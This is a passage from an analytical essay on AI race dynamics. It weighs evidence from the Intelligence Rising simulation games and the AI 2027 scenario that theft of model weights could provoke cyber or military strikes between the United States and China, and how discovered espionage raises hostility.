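No country is known to have stolen a decisive AI model, so the nearest thing to evidence about what would follow comes from games and fiction. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. It often came late and surprised the victims, who lost a lead they had built over the whole game.

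Some late thefts led to cyber or military attacks and others to negotiations, while in other games neither side responded and both went on to deploy their AI. In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. In one, China used a cyber operation either to halt an American project or to be in a position to steal the result, so players too used the same access for theft and sabotage.

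Gruetzemacher and his co-authors conclude that theft of weights or secrets is among the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in a race. This counts against the argument that leakage makes a strike less likely because the follower feels safer. The same theft also deprives the leader of a victory it was about to win, and the leader may respond with force.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario co-written by Kokotajlo, tells a similar story in more detail. In February 2027 China steals a model called Agent-2 from the leading American company. The president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI developer, but they do little damage because China has concentrated 40 per cent of its AI computing power at a site cut off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

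By August the United States has tightened security and caught China's last spy. China is running the stolen model but is two months behind. American AI research is moving at 25 times its ordinary pace, so those two months amount to about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Some Chinese officials want to try another theft, while others urge action against Taiwan, which makes most of the American companies' chips. The US government asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres in case the American lead is threatened.

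The scenario contains all three predicted effects. China tries theft first and considers force after theft becomes harder, while the leading country prepares to strike before it loses its lead. But the writers chose every event, so the story shows only that informed people find this sequence plausible.

The games are slightly better evidence because the players made their own choices, but they too prove little. The three people who ran them also designed the game, decided the results of many moves, and wrote the report. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they do not compare how often war followed in games with and without a theft. Most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, often with players who already worried about AI risk. Players had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave, and they did not face the consequences of a real war.

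### Discovered spying and hostility

Theft may calm the thief, but it can also anger a victim who discovers it, as the retaliation in *AI 2027* illustrates. The insurance argument leaves out this cost. In 1946 the exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely.

Sceptics reply that even allies spy on each other, that governments expect it, and that their public outrage is mostly ritual. They think the fight over who will own a decisive technology creates far more hostility than spying does. They are probably right about routine espionage, but discovering an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive post is more likely to change how a government sees its rival.

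Hostility affects the strike calculation because a government that thinks worse of its rival expects more harm from the rival's dominance. If a discovered theft raised H for the United States from 100 to 150, a 40 per cent chance of a Chinese lead would be enough to justify an early strike, down from 60 per cent. With one-way leakage, the United States discovers the thefts and also lacks insurance, so the same theft could make China less likely to strike and the United States more likely to.

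The American response to leakage has been much milder so far. Washington responded to the Google thefts with prosecution and sanctions, and to distillation with public accusations and diplomatic complaints. None of those losses threatened to decide the race, so these responses are weak evidence of how Washington would respond to one that did.
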